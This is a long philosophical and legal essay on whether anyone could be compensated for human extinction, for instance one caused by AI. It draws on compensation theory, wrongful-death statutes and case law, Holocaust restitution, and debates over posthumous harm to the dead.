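# Compensation for human extinction when no one is left to receive it

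## What does compensation require, and what does extinction take away?

Compensation is something of value that one party gives another to make up for a loss, an injury or a burden. Courts order it after accidents, governments pay it when they take land for a road, and economists use it to judge whether a project leaves anyone worse off. In each of these settings, someone is alive to receive it. Human extinction, which here means the death of all living humans in one catastrophe, would leave no survivors or descendants to receive compensation.

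In October 2025, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine asked in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* who would pay if artificial intelligence (AI) wiped out humanity, a possibility that the people who run big AI labs do not always deny. He doubted that the question was well formed, since there would be "no humans left to sue, so nobody will pay for that". No one would remain either to bring a claim or to answer one. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, sees a real gap in the law here, because he thinks that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible.

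"Nobody will pay" can mean that the victims get nothing, that people now living under the risk get nothing, or that the developers bear no cost. It can also suggest that nobody should be allowed to impose the risk. These claims are separate. A fine that goes to the treasury burdens a developer without compensating any victim. A yearly payment to everyone alive might compensate people for living with the danger, but it would do nothing for them once they are dead.

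### Being no worse off

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose that Y does an act, A, at X's expense. A payment fully compensates X if X, with the act done and the payment in hand, is no worse off than X would have been with no act and no payment. Write u for how well off X is and C for the payment, and the condition is:

u(A, C) ≥ u(not A, 0)

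Economists express the same idea with indifference curves, each connecting all the situations a person ranks as equally good. Full compensation puts X on at least as high a curve as before. Nozick assumed that X takes reasonable precautions, so Y owes nothing for losses X could easily have avoided. He also distinguished full compensation, which is only just enough to make up for the loss, from market compensation, the price X and Y would have reached by bargaining beforehand. The market price is usually higher because X would have held out for a share of Y's gain.

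In a footnote, Nozick asked whether X has to be indifferent at the time of the act or at the time of the payment. He noted that using the later date would encourage people to do harm, since victims recover over time. After extinction, no one would be left to be indifferent at the later date, so if anyone's indifference counts, it must be the indifference of people judging before the event.

Death is already hard to fit into this definition. In *Trying to value a life*, John Broome considers an immediate death with no bequests allowed. Money is no use to the dead person, so a larger C does not raise the left-hand side of the inequality, and no finite sum will bring it up to the right-hand side. Broome concludes that a life which a project is going to destroy must have an infinite monetary value. The value is infinite because the money cannot reach the person. It does not measure how good the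 life was, since someone with one pleasant hour left would get the same figure as a healthy child. Both of Broome's stipulations matter, because a person with some warning could spend the money before dying, and a person who could leave it to a daughter might think it worth having.

In *Theories of compensation*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (1989) takes the US Supreme Court's phrase "a full and perfect equivalent" and distinguishes two kinds of equivalent. Means-replacing compensation gives a person another way to reach the same goal, as an artificial limb does for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation helps the person pursue a different goal, and Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for someone in mourning. Both may leave people as well off as before, but ends-displacing compensation makes them well off in a different way.

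Many economists would consider the two kinds of compensation equally good, since both put the person back on the same indifference curve. Goodin thinks the difference matters whenever the loss is compulsory, because forcing new goals on people, even equally good ones, breaks up the life they had chosen. He compares it to selling a man's house without his knowledge and then telling him that the price was excellent. Only ends-displacing compensation is possible for irreplaceable things, so Goodin concludes that preventing their loss is better than compensating for it.

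In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, Madock (2021) argues that neither kind of compensation would be adequate for the people of Tuvalu or Kiribati, whose islands may disappear under the sea, and that offering them money might even demean them. He would add public apologies and truth commissions to whatever help they receive. In *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, Cooter (2003) holds that money cannot compensate parents whose child has died.

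In both cases, though, the people who suffered the loss are still there to find the payment inadequate. The islanders need somewhere to live, and the parents can at least receive an acknowledgement of what happened. After extinction, the first problem is whether compensation can help anyone at all. A new limb helps only someone who still wants to walk, and a cruise helps only someone who can go on it. Neither kind of compensation is of use to the dead, unless some of their goals outlive them.

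### Harm, wrong and the date of payment

A payment may make up for a person's loss and still leave a wrong unrepaired. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, gives the example of a stolen bicycle. The thief harms the owner by causing a loss, which an accident could also have caused, and wrongs the owner by violating their right to the bicycle. A new bicycle makes up for the harm but does not repair the wrong.

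Philosophers disagree about whether payment can ever repair a wrong. Gerald Gaus, as summarised in Chapman's introduction to *Compensatory Justice* (1991), holds that aggressors can repay the harm they did but that "transfer of resources cannot right a wrong". Hayenhjelm thinks payment sometimes can, if the payment itself expresses regret. She imagines a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner a whole collection of seashells. The shells are worth far less than the gramophone, yet the owner may well accept that the child has put things right. She contrasts this with a dining club whose members wreck restaurants year after year and pay generously each time, which repairs only the damage.

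On either view, extinction would leave the wrong unrepaired. A payment that expresses regret needs someone to feel the regret and someone to offer it to, and both would be dead. People can also be harmed without being wronged. A climber who freely accepts a danger and dies of it has suffered a very great harm, though perhaps no one has wronged him. That possibility is much of the reason payment in advance is interesting.

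Lawyers and economists call a payment ex post if it comes after a harm and goes to those who suffered it. An ex ante payment is for bearing a risk, and is owed whether or not the harm happens. Under an ex post rule, the owner of a factory that handles explosives pays the injured after a blast. Under an ex ante rule, the owner pays every nearby household a yearly sum, which they keep even if the factory never blows up. When the harm is extinction, only an ex ante payment can reach anyone. But that payment is for exposure to the risk, and it is an open question whether people who accepted it have also been compensated for their deaths.

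### What one death removes, and what extinction removes

Compensation after a harm requires a payer with the means to pay, a recipient, something of value to the recipient, a time when they can enjoy it, and someone who can enforce payment if the payer refuses.

| What compensation needs | One wrongful death | A catastrophe that leaves one per cent alive | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payer | Usually still there | Perhaps dead or bankrupt | None |
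| A recipient | The victim is gone; family and estate remain | Most victims are gone; injured and bereaved people remain | None |
| Something of value to the recipient | Money is useless to the victim but useful to the family | Money may be worthless; food and medicine are not | Nothing, for want of a recipient |
| A time to enjoy it | Over for the victim, not for the family | Over for the dead, not for the survivors | None after the event |
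| An enforcer | Courts | Courts may have collapsed; survivors could rebuild them | None |

The second and third rows are separate requirements, as a case in Goodin's chapter shows. Courts have awarded damages for lost enjoyment of life to people whose brain injuries left them unaware of any loss. These victims exist and receive the money, but they can get nothing out of it. Goodin explains such awards by deterrence and cites the legal maxim that "it should not be cheaper to kill than to maim". A court can therefore make a wrongdoer pay in full without compensating the victim.

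A single death removes the recipient, the value and the time for the person who dies, but it leaves other people alive. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a claim for injury under the early common law ended when the victim died, until legislatures passed statutes giving claims to the estate and to relatives. Extinction removes the heirs, the mourners, the judge and the defendant as well.

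A catastrophe that spared one person in a hundred would be very different from extinction, despite the similar death toll, because some 80 million people would still be alive to hold claims, though those claims might be worth little for years. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil describes some harms as "practically non-compensable", including extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and accidents that kill perhaps a million people, after which the damages would bankrupt the company responsible and most of the award would go unpaid. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* likewise lists both extinction and the collapse of the courts as reasons why nobody could enforce a judgment.

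These cases are much alike for the purpose of deterring a company, since it escapes most of the bill in all of them, but they differ greatly for the victims. Bankruptcy and legal collapse can keep claimants from being paid, though people can sometimes get around this with insurance, public money or a court that reopens ten years later. Extinction leaves no claimant to pay.

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone (Effective Altruism Forum, *Derek Parfit*). He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would also end everything that humanity might have gone on to do. Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, call views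 like his "further-loss" views and contrast them with "equivalence" views, which hold that extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about.

The point about compensation does not depend on who is right in that dispute. Someone who holds an equivalence view can agree that only extinction leaves no one to compensate. The point also does not show that extinction is worse, because the people who die in the 99 per cent catastrophe cannot be compensated either.

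### The argument in steps

Put together, these considerations yield a short argument:

1. Compensation must benefit the person harmed.
2. Extinction leaves no such person.
3. Payment to other people, or at another time, does not count.
4. So no payment can answer for extinction.

The argument draws on several literatures and seems to have no canonical statement. The first premise comes from the philosophy of compensation, particularly Nozick and Goodin. The second is mentioned in passing in writing about AI and liability, and philosophers of death have debated its basis for much longer. Hardly anyone explicitly defends the third, and people who say that nobody could sue after extinction generally take it for granted. Broome comes closest to making the whole argument, but he considers only one death and rules out bequests.

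Yet most of what is specific to extinction comes from the third premise. The first two apply equally to murder, which also leaves no victim to benefit. If they are true, no court has ever compensated a murdered person, and many lawyers would accept that. After a murder, however, there are relatives to pay, and one can argue about whether paying them counts as compensation. Extinction leaves nobody else to pay, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to find a recipient at some other time or show that the dead can be recipients.

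Premise 1 can be tested against legal practice, by looking at who receives the money when the law pays for a death and whether courts are compensating the victim, compensating someone else or only charging the wrongdoer. Premise 2 depends on whether the dead themselves can be compensated. McMahan's *Death and the Value of Life* (1988) defines the "Existence Requirement" as the principle that a person can suffer a misfortune only while he exists. Followers of Epicurus need this principle to show that death is no misfortune for the one who dies, but it is awkward for defenders of premise 2. If a payment cannot benefit the dead because they no longer exist, one can ask how death could have harmed them, and if it did not, the victims of extinction have nothing to be compensated for. Those who think that death is a harm and that the dead cannot be compensated for it have to explain why no longer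 existing prevents compensation but not harm.

The half of Premise 3 about other people depends on whether other generations, or anyone else, could receive the compensation. The half about other times depends on whether people can accept compensation in advance for a risk of extinction, and on how much they would have to be paid.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. They show only that no payment would compensate the people whom extinction kills. A payment might answer for extinction in some other way, for instance by making developers bear the cost of the danger before a catastrophe happens. Even if no payment can answer for extinction in any way, the impossibility of compensation does not by itself show that the risk must be forbidden.

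## Who receives the money when the law pays for a death?

In 1808 Lord Ellenborough, an English judge, ruled in *Baker v Bolton and others* that a death "could not be complained of as an injury" in a civil court, so nobody could be paid for one. An accident had thrown a man and his wife from the roof of a coach, and she later died. The husband sued for the loss of her company and help. Lord Ellenborough let the jury compensate him for his own bruises, and for his distress and the loss of her company until she died, but not for anything after that.

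McClurg (1990) points out in *It's a Wonderful Life* that Ellenborough gave no reasons and cited no authority for his rule that relatives could not sue over a death, yet American judges repeated it in hundreds of cases. Because the victim's own claim also ended at death, a coach owner owed damages for breaking a passenger's leg but owed nothing to the passenger or his widow for killing him.

The statutes that replaced these rules let relatives claim compensation for their own losses. They passed the victim's claim to the estate, which is the property and debts that a dead person leaves for someone else to settle.

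### What the relatives lost

The Fatal Accidents Act 1846, often called Lord Campbell's Act, gave the victim's immediate family a right to sue. Juries could award whatever they thought proportionate to the injury, but the courts soon decided that only financial injury counted.

*George Franklin, Administrator of Thomas Franklin, Deceased v The South Eastern Railway* (1858) concerned an infirm old man who was paid 3s 6d a week for carrying coals to hospital wards. His son did the carrying because the father could not, and the son then died in an accident. The court held that the damages depended on the financial benefit the father could reasonably have expected if his son had lived, whether or not he had a legal right to it. The son's help with the coals counted as such a benefit. The damages did not cover the years of life the son had lost or the father's grief. In *Taff Vale Railway v Jenkins*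 (1913), the House of Lords confirmed that the Acts gave relatives nothing for injured feelings.

Under this approach, the compensation for a death depends on who relied on the person who died. McClurg quotes an American court that observed in 1973 that the average child would have a negative worth if judges applied the rule literally, because children cost more than they bring in. He also notes that under the traditional American rule, a wrongful-death claim failed if the victim left no dependent survivors.

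The *Fatal Accidents Act 1976* now governs these claims in England and Wales. The executor normally brings the claim, but the money goes to the dependants according to what each of them lost. Possible dependants include spouses and former spouses, partners who had lived with the victim for two years, parents and grandparents, children and grandchildren, and brothers, sisters, uncles, aunts and their descendants. A cousin who expected nothing from the victim is on this list but has no lost support to claim.

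Section 1A of the *Fatal Accidents Act 1976* also provides for a fixed bereavement payment, which has been £15,120 since May 2020. Far fewer people can claim it. It goes to the victim's spouse, civil partner or cohabiting partner, or to the parents of a child under 18 who had never married, and two parents have to split a single payment. A woman whose father dies gets none of it, and neither do the parents of a man who dies at thirty. Because the sum is the same for every death, it is closer to an official acknowledgement of bereavement than to a measure of anyone's grief, let alone of what the dead person lost.

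### What the estate can claim

In England, the Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934 allowed most of a victim's own claims to survive for the benefit of the estate. The same person can bring both the estate's claim and the dependants' claim. In *Rose v Ford*, a father did so after his daughter lost a leg and then died. He recovered £300 for himself and his wife as dependants, and another £500 as administrator of his daughter's estate for her pain and the loss of her leg.

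The 1934 Act limited what an estate could claim. Under a passage of the Act quoted by i-law, a law-report service, courts had to ignore any loss or gain that the death itself brought to the estate, apart from funeral expenses. But the father in *Rose v Ford* also sought compensation for the years his daughter would have lived. The trial judge refused, but in 1937 the House of Lords held that this claim too had passed to her estate.

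For the next 45 years, English estates could collect small damages for a shortened life. *Benham v Gambling* (1941) concerned a child of two and a half who died on the day of an accident without regaining consciousness. Viscount Simon reasoned that the damages were for lost happiness and that no one could assume a life would have been happy throughout. The House of Lords cut the award from £1,200 to £200, according to the later judgment in *Naylor v Yorkshire Electricity Board* (vLex). Parliament abolished such damages in 1982.

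In 1939, a barrister argued in the Court of Appeal that awards to a dead person's estate for the loss of life should be token amounts. He pointed out the oddity that the estate "is receiving something for the loss of someone else's life", in the words of a court report in Papers Past's *“Expectation” of Life*.

### Damages for the lost life itself

Some American states allow damages for the loss of life itself. Lawyers call these hedonic damages because they compensate for the enjoyment the victim would have had, not for earnings. Robles (2011), in *Tort Law—Hedonic Damages—Arkansas's Application of Hedonic Damages to Wrongful-Death Suits*, counted only a small minority of states that allowed them in wrongful-death suits. Arkansas has let estates claim for loss of life since 2001, and its supreme court defines the loss as the value the victim would have placed on his or her own life. In Connecticut,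 juries have awarded separate amounts for the lost enjoyment of life's activities and for "death itself", a practice that the law firm Wiggin (2019) criticises as paying twice for one loss.

In 2018 the Supreme Court of Hawaii went further and upheld an award to the estate of a child who died before birth. Leah Castro, a pregnant prisoner, had reported bleeding four or five times without receiving medical care, and her daughter was stillborn. Castro sued both for herself and as the representative of her daughter's estate. A trial judge awarded her $350,000 for her own distress and loss, and the estate $250,000 for the loss of life itself. The state objected that a fetus has no enjoyment of life to lose. Chief Justice Recktenwald (2018), in *Castro v. Melchor*, replied that Hawaiian law does not require victims to be aware of what they have lost, and that a rule against such damages would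 leave a wrongdoer better off for killing a child in the womb than for injuring one.

Other courts refuse to award hedonic damages for death itself. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that "only a living person" can recover for the amenities of life, according to *Legal Decisions Involving Hedonic Damages*, a list of cases from the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL). Maine's courts allow hedonic damages for the time between injury and death but not after it, according to UMSL's *Hedonic Damages Legal Decisions from 1985* (2022).

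McClurg accepts the usual objection that no sum can make a dead person whole. He replies that most states already award estates damages for the pain victims felt before dying, and that this money comforts the victims no more than payment for the death itself would. His charge of inconsistency is fair, but it leaves open whether either payment compensates the victim.

Robles finds a different puzzle in the Arkansas law, which the legislature placed in the statute on claims that survive the victim's death. Such statutes preserve the claims victims could have brought if they had lived, but a victim who had lived could not have sued for the loss of his life.

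Two later papers defend these damages against the objection in different ways. Pressman (2021), in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, grants that the dead arguably cannot be compensated, but supports the damages because people would otherwise take too little care to avoid killing. Williams (2012), in *Lost Life and Life Projects*, objects that present law values victims only for what they did for their families. He suggests paying the estate, so that the victim's will can direct the money to projects the victim cared about. This could benefit the victim only if the dead can benefit from anything.

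Apart from these awards, courts generally respect the principle that compensation must benefit the person harmed. They treat widows and children as people harmed in their own right and compensate them for their own losses.

### When the heirs are dead too

The property of someone who dies without heirs ordinarily passes to the state. The Nazis had murdered many Jewish owners together with all their relatives, so after the Holocaust this rule would have given their houses and bank accounts to the German states, the legal successors of the Third Reich.

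*Restitution of Victims' Assets*, a chapter by the staff of a US presidential commission, describes another recipient, chosen by the American occupation authorities in Germany. A law of November 1947 promised to return property taken from the victims of persecution. In June 1948 the military government appointed a charity, the Jewish Restitution Successor Organization (JRSO), to claim heirless Jewish property in the American zone. One American general had argued instead that any successor should be a German body and spend the money in Germany.

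The JRSO had until the end of 1948 to file claims. More than 300 employees worked around the clock, copying Jewish-sounding names from land registers, tax returns and bank files, and filed over 163,000 claims. Many of the Germans who now held the property delayed, hoping for a milder law, so the JRSO settled with four of the German states for lump sums totaling roughly $12 million. It could spend the money on relief, rehabilitation and resettlement for Jews anywhere in the world. Similar bodies followed in the British and French zones, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Jewish Successor Organizations*.

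Jewish communities that had re-formed in Germany contested these organisations' right to synagogues and cemeteries. Some living heirs had missed the deadline, and one complained that the army was giving her property "to who knows whom". The JRSO agreed to return property to such people for a fee, and had dealt with more than 4,800 of their claims by 1955. The argument over who the rightful recipients are has continued with the Claims Conference, a later successor body. *In Holocaust restitution, a debate over aiding survivors or compensating heirs*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that some lawyers accuse it of giving away private property.

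The JRSO recovered stolen property, and the settlements put no price on the owners' lives. But the case shows that governments can create a recipient after a mass killing when the usual recipients are dead, and that the beneficiaries need not be the victims' relatives or live in the same country. The arrangement also required an occupying army, a functioning legal system and many living Jews who needed help.

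### From one death to everyone

Suppose a factory in England negligently releases a poisonous gas, and its owner can pay any bill, since insolvency is a separate problem. The gas first kills one woman, a teacher who supported her husband, two small children and widowed mother. All four can claim for the lost support, and her husband also receives the £15,120 bereavement award. Her estate can claim for any pain she felt before she died, but that money goes to her heirs, not to her.

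When only some members of a family die, the claims tend to pass to the survivors. i-law's *Hay and Another v. Hughes* (1975) concerned a couple killed in a road accident, whose children, aged four and two, were living with their grandmother. The action sought damages for the loss of the mother's care. In a British Columbia case in Landscapes of Injustice (1942), a baby outlived its mother by a few days and inherited half of her estate, which passed to the father when the baby died.

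If the gas kills the teacher, her husband and both children at once, no one can claim a bereavement payment for any of them, because only they were eligible to claim for one another. The widowed mother can still claim for the support she has lost. The teacher's brother, who never expected any money from her, has no such claim, although he might inherit something.

If the gas kills the whole town, the mother and the brother probably die as well. Some of the dead will have relatives elsewhere, but if they have none, whatever their estates recover will go to the state. The state was not bereaved, but it can spend the money on the injured or on the people who have to live near the site.

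If everyone in the country died, there would be no treasury to take the heirless estates and no local court to hear a claim. After the Second World War, the American authorities returned much looted property to the governments of the countries it had come from and left those governments to find the owners. Here, no government would be left to do that. But emigrants and relatives abroad would still be alive, and other countries could set up a body like the Jewish Restitution Successor Organization (JRSO) to collect the money for them.

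In the cases so far, whenever one recipient disappeared, a more distant one could take its place. If the gas kills everyone on Earth, there are no emigrants left and no foreign governments to appoint a successor. An estate holds money for heirs and creditors, and a successor organisation holds it for people in need. With all of those people dead, the money would be of no use to anyone, even if a computer kept adding interest to a dead woman's account until the power failed.

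## Can the dead themselves be compensated?

Payments to estates and relatives help the living. The dead themselves can be compensated only if death harms them, since nobody owes compensation to someone who has lost nothing.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) thought that death harms no one. In a letter that survives in *Vitae philosophorum*, an ancient collection of philosophers' lives, he calls death "nothing to us", because it has not come while we exist, and "when death is come, we are not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) explains his reasoning. Epicurus believed that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, so anything else is good or bad for a person only if it brings them pleasure or pain. Being dead is neither a pleasure nor a pain and brings neither, so it is not bad for the dead person. Dying can still be bad for a person,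 because it can hurt.

If Epicurus is right, a catastrophe that killed everyone painlessly in their sleep would harm none of them. Whoever caused it would owe the dead nothing for their deaths, though perhaps something for any fear they felt beforehand.

The best-known reply comes from Thomas Nagel's 1970 essay "Death". An event can be bad for someone because of what it keeps away. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, and the same unconsciousness would be bad for someone who slept through a joyful occasion. Later philosophers turned this idea into a comparison of whole lives. If L is how well a person's life goes from beginning to end, then:

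harm of a death = L(without that death) − L(with it)

Demirli (2025), in *The Cost of Dying*, gives the example of Alexander Pushkin, who died in a duel at 37. His death was bad for him because he would otherwise have had many more good years. Philosophers disagree about when it was bad for him. Ben Bradley thinks the harm occurred during the fifty or so years that Pushkin might still have lived. Fred Feldman thinks it has no date, and Demirli agrees with Feldman.

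This deprivation account explains how death can harm people who no longer exist, but it does not by itself show that they can be compensated. Someone can accept it and still agree with Epicurus that only experiences matter. On this view, Pushkin's death was bad for him because it deprived him of pleasures, but a statue put up later does nothing for him because it gives him none. Heathwood (2026) points out in *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the debate, that this combination is coherent. The combination also gives a reason why no longer existing might prevent compensation but not harm, because death takes experiences away and nothing that happens afterwards can add any. The dead can be compensated only if something other than experience can be good or bad for people.

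### How a later event could matter to someone who has died

There is a good case that people's lives can go better or worse in ways they never experience. Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back, though he never finds out and never suffers for it. This still seems bad for him. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people in a tank the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people think they would be better off really doing these things, even if they could never tell the difference.

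If people can suffer harms they never feel, perhaps they can suffer some of them after death. But a man who never learns that his friends betrayed him still exists when they do it. McMahan's Existence Requirement holds that a person can suffer a misfortune only while he exists, which would allow the betrayal to count as a misfortune for him but exclude any damage to his reputation after he dies.

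In the 1970s, the philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to get round this by arguing that the harm falls on a person's interests, which can outlast the person. Heathwood recounts that Feinberg gave up this view in 1984 because it made it sound "as if each interest were a little person in its own right". Feinberg then adopted the solution that George Pitcher defended in an article that year. As Hauskeller (2017) summarises it, the victim of a posthumous harm is the "ante-mortem person", the living person who existed before the death.

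This need not mean that a later event changes the past. Heathwood explains why with the example of a smoker who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes another in five years, she makes it true that today's was not her last, but she does not cause anything to happen today. Similarly, if a man wants to be cremated and his family buries him, the burial makes it true that he spent his life with a wish that would go unfulfilled. If having such a wish is bad for someone at the time they have it, he was worse off while he was alive, although nobody knew it then.

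Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* reports Pitcher's view that people resist the idea that the dead can be harmed because they assume a harm must change the victim and the victim must be aware of it. A parent who has not yet heard that their daughter has just died in India is a counterexample to both assumptions. Luper, in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, likewise argues that later events can bring about harms without backward causation.

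The account probably has a worse problem than backward causation: the dead no longer have their wishes. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. If the son no longer wants to at fifty, he seems to lose nothing by staying at home. Derek Parfit replied that some wishes depend on our still having them later and others do not. People who want a walk this evening usually want it only if they still feel like it then, but nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it when the time comes. Heathwood is not fully satisfied, because even if the boy had insisted that he wanted the ride whatever he might feel at fifty, it is hard to believe that he would be missing anything.

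### From posthumous harm to posthumous benefit

If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, and burying a man who wanted to be cremated can make his life worse, then cremating him as he wished can make it better. Heathwood thinks that posthumous benefit is possible if and only if posthumous harm is, and lists "compensating the dead for mistreatment while alive" among the things we might have reason to do if the dead can be benefited.

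Nozick's condition for full compensation is that the person ends up no worse off. This condition would apply differently to a death if how well off someone is depends on how their whole life goes, including whether their wishes come true. A payment made after death could then benefit the person, though it may not be enough. Full compensation is possible only if later events could add at least as much to the life as the death took from it.

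For most people, this will not be full compensation. Karhu, in *Non-Compensable Harms*, grants that many killings may be partly compensable in this way, but doubts that many are fully so. It is hard to see what could make up for losing decades of happy life, and most of what people want for themselves requires them to be alive. Unlike a healthy student of twenty, an old composer with a month to live and an unperformed opera might be an exception.

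Fulfilling some wishes may not benefit the person who held them. Parfit described meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting her to recover. She does recover, but he never hears of it, and it seems odd to say that his life has gone better. One response is to count only wishes about a person's own life, or only aims that the person did something to bring about. The philosopher Mark Overvold counted only wishes for things that can happen only while the person exists, which leaves no wishes for posthumous payments to fulfil.

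### Stemplowska's argument from justice

The political theorist Stemplowska, in *Duties to the Dead*, thinks that the dead can benefit from what we do, but she offers an argument that does not require it. Following Feinberg, she uses the term surviving preferences for wishes held in life about things that can still come true after the person's death. Her argument has four steps:

1. Justice is partly a matter of the opportunities people have to get what they want, because respecting people means taking account of what they care about.
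2. Some of what people want can come about after they die.
3. Other people can therefore still open or close the opportunity for it after the death.
4. So if an injustice closed such an opportunity, other people can reduce that injustice even though its victim is dead.

Her main example is a writer who does not know that someone has stolen her manuscript from the publisher. Returning the manuscript would remove an obstacle to her becoming a published novelist, whether she was alive or dead by then. Some wishes can only be fulfilled after death, such as Chopin's wish to have his heart buried in Warsaw.

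Stemplowska thinks only some wishes create claims. She excludes wishes that conflict with other people's just claims, wishes that are merely a product of injustice or that the person disowned, and perhaps very irrational ones. Fulfilling a wish also has to respect what the person valued. For example, someone who wants to be an excellent judge of crowds might guess that a room of 11 people holds 100. Sending in another 89 people would make the guess correct, but it wouldn't make that person a better judge.

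Step 1 is open to challenge because most surviving preferences seem to be about the world. Ronald Dworkin held that a government should make people equal in their own circumstances, not in how far the world matches their vision of it. Stemplowska answers that some of these preferences are more personal than they look. If a woman raises the money for a forest, the forest is partly her achievement, even if other people plant the trees after she dies. Stemplowska also thinks it arbitrary to ignore what people want for the world when they may care about it more than about their own comfort.

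One might also object that nobody has asked the victim whether she wants the compensation. If vandals spoil a fence that someone has been painting, a stranger should not repaint it while the painter is asleep. Stemplowska agrees, but thinks this is because living people can change their minds, whereas the dead cannot and so keep the goals they had. This seems right for a novelist who wanted her book published, but less so if the world has changed so much that nobody can say what she would have wanted in it.

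Mitigation, in her sense, is anything that reduces the injustice a victim suffered, however slightly. On what she calls the permissive view, any improvement in the victim's position counts. If a murdered daughter wanted people to notice and remember her, her parents can mitigate the injustice by setting up a scholarship in her memory, because this gives her something she wanted. On the narrow view, the improvement must make up for a particular loss. Suppose a murdered activist was going to give money to a forest fund, and someone else gives it in her place. If she cared about the forest, and not only about giving the money herself, this restores part of what the murder took away. A donation to the oil industry would not, even though the murder also took away her opportunity to make one.

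The donation resembles Goodin's means-replacing compensation, since it serves the activist's goal by other means. The scholarship is closer to his ends-displacing kind because it serves a different goal from those the murder cut off, but it does not force a new goal on the daughter, who had wanted to be remembered. Neither comes close to full compensation, because the most important loss is the victim's life, and Stemplowska says that clearly nobody can rectify that.

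### Surviving duties and symbolic compensation

Meyer, in *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*, relies on weaker assumptions. He assumes for the sake of argument that the dead either do not exist or cannot be affected by anything we do, and argues that we can still have duties to them.

In Meyer's example, a fictionalised Alfred Nobel has an accident while hiking in remote mountains with his friend Barbara. He has left no instructions for his fortune, and as he is dying he makes her promise to make sure it funds a science prize. While he lives, he has a right that she keep her word. His right ends when he dies, but the reasons for it remain. Barbara gave her promise to him, and everyone has an interest in being able to trust promises that they won't be alive to check. Meyer therefore thinks that her duty survives, and that other people may have reason to penalise her if she fails to fulfil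 it. The duty requires an identifiable living person, such as Barbara, who is bound by it.

Most victims of injustice were given no such promise. Meyer suggests that people generally have an interest in having the reputation they deserve, and that for victims of a grave wrong this includes public recognition of what others did to them. The living can provide that recognition with a monument, a speech or a day of remembrance. He calls such acts symbolic compensation, through which people express that they would really compensate the victims if they could. These acts don't improve the victims' well-being, but they make it true of the victims that someone fulfilled a duty towards them. They must also be sincere, because putting up a monument in order to think well of oneself defeats the purpose.

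On Meyer's account, symbolic compensation starts from the fact that real compensation is impossible. The living can still offer it for the sake of the dead, but it does not make up for any part of the victims' loss.

### "The slain are truly slain"

Meyer and Stemplowska both argue against a remark by the German philosopher Max Horkheimer, who wrote to Walter Benjamin in 1937 that past injustice is over and done with, and that "the slain are truly slain".

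Several later philosophers agree with at least part of this. Ernest Partridge wrote in 1981 that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life", although he thought it possible to wrong the dead. James Stacey Taylor denies that the dead can be harmed or wronged. The historian De Baets (2023), in *The posthumous dignity of dead persons*, thinks that, strictly speaking, we cannot benefit them. He nevertheless drew up a declaration of the living's duties to the dead, such as identifying them and burying them decently. He thinks the living are the ones who benefit, since they can expect similar treatment when they die. The United Nations recognises five kinds of reparation for grave abuses. De Baets holds that four of them (restitution, compensation, rehabilitation and prevention) come too late for the dead, and that the fifth, symbolic reparation, satisfies only the survivors.

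Pitcher could agree with Partridge's sentence if "alter" means "cause a change in". They disagree about whether a wish coming true can matter to someone if it made no difference to how any moment of their life felt. Hedonists say it cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Velleman takes a position in between. He rejects Pitcher's account because he thinks that how well off people are at the moment cannot depend on their relation to the future, but he allows that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and therefore the value of a person's life. Heathwood leaves the question open. Stemplowska and Meyer do not need to settle it, which makes their positions easier to defend, but their positions also offer the dead less.

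Even on Pitcher's side of the argument, the dead can gain only so much. Demirli imagines a parent who dies while her child is a baby. A foster family then brings the child up exactly as she would have wished. This fulfils her wish for the child, but not her wish to bring the child up herself, which nobody else can fulfil.

### What is left after extinction

The novelist's publisher is alive to receive the manuscript, and Barbara comes down from the mountain, but in an extinction they would be dead too. A surviving duty lasts only as long as someone is bound by it, so if everyone dies in the catastrophe, no human being is left to owe the dead anything. Symbolic compensation also needs living people to perform it. On Meyer's view it needs living witnesses as well, because acknowledgement can be expressed only towards the living.

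Stemplowska says that the surviving preferences we are most likely to know about concern the welfare of people's children, their political projects and being remembered. Extinction would also defeat nearly all of these. A parent's children may still flourish after the parent dies in a car crash, but not if everyone dies. If Pitcher is right, extinction would harm its victims both by killing them and by defeating most of what they had wanted to happen after their deaths.

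Extinction would also defeat a proposal for cases where the victim can't be compensated. Saul Smilansky, in *A Difficulty Concerning Compensation*, finds it absurd that wrongdoers can end up owing less by doing more harm, for instance by killing someone they would have had to pay for injuring. Karhu replies that the killer must make up the shortfall by doing good elsewhere. After extinction, no killer would be left to do this, and perhaps only animals would be left to benefit.

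Some wishes do not depend on other people, however, and machines might outlast us. Suppose an AI developer sets aside equipment and money to carry out people's wishes after they die, and later causes the catastrophe that kills them.

The simplest plan is a monument. Machines would build a granite wall and carve into it the name of everyone who died. This would fulfill the wishes of the few people who may have wanted exactly that. But most people who want a memorial want someone to remember them by it, and a wall that nobody will ever read doesn't give them that. The wall wouldn't be symbolic compensation either, unless the machines had attitudes to express. The developer's staff could express their own attitudes when they ordered the wall, but they would be claiming that they would help the victims if they could. At that point the victims would still be alive, and the staff could help them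 by not causing the catastrophe.

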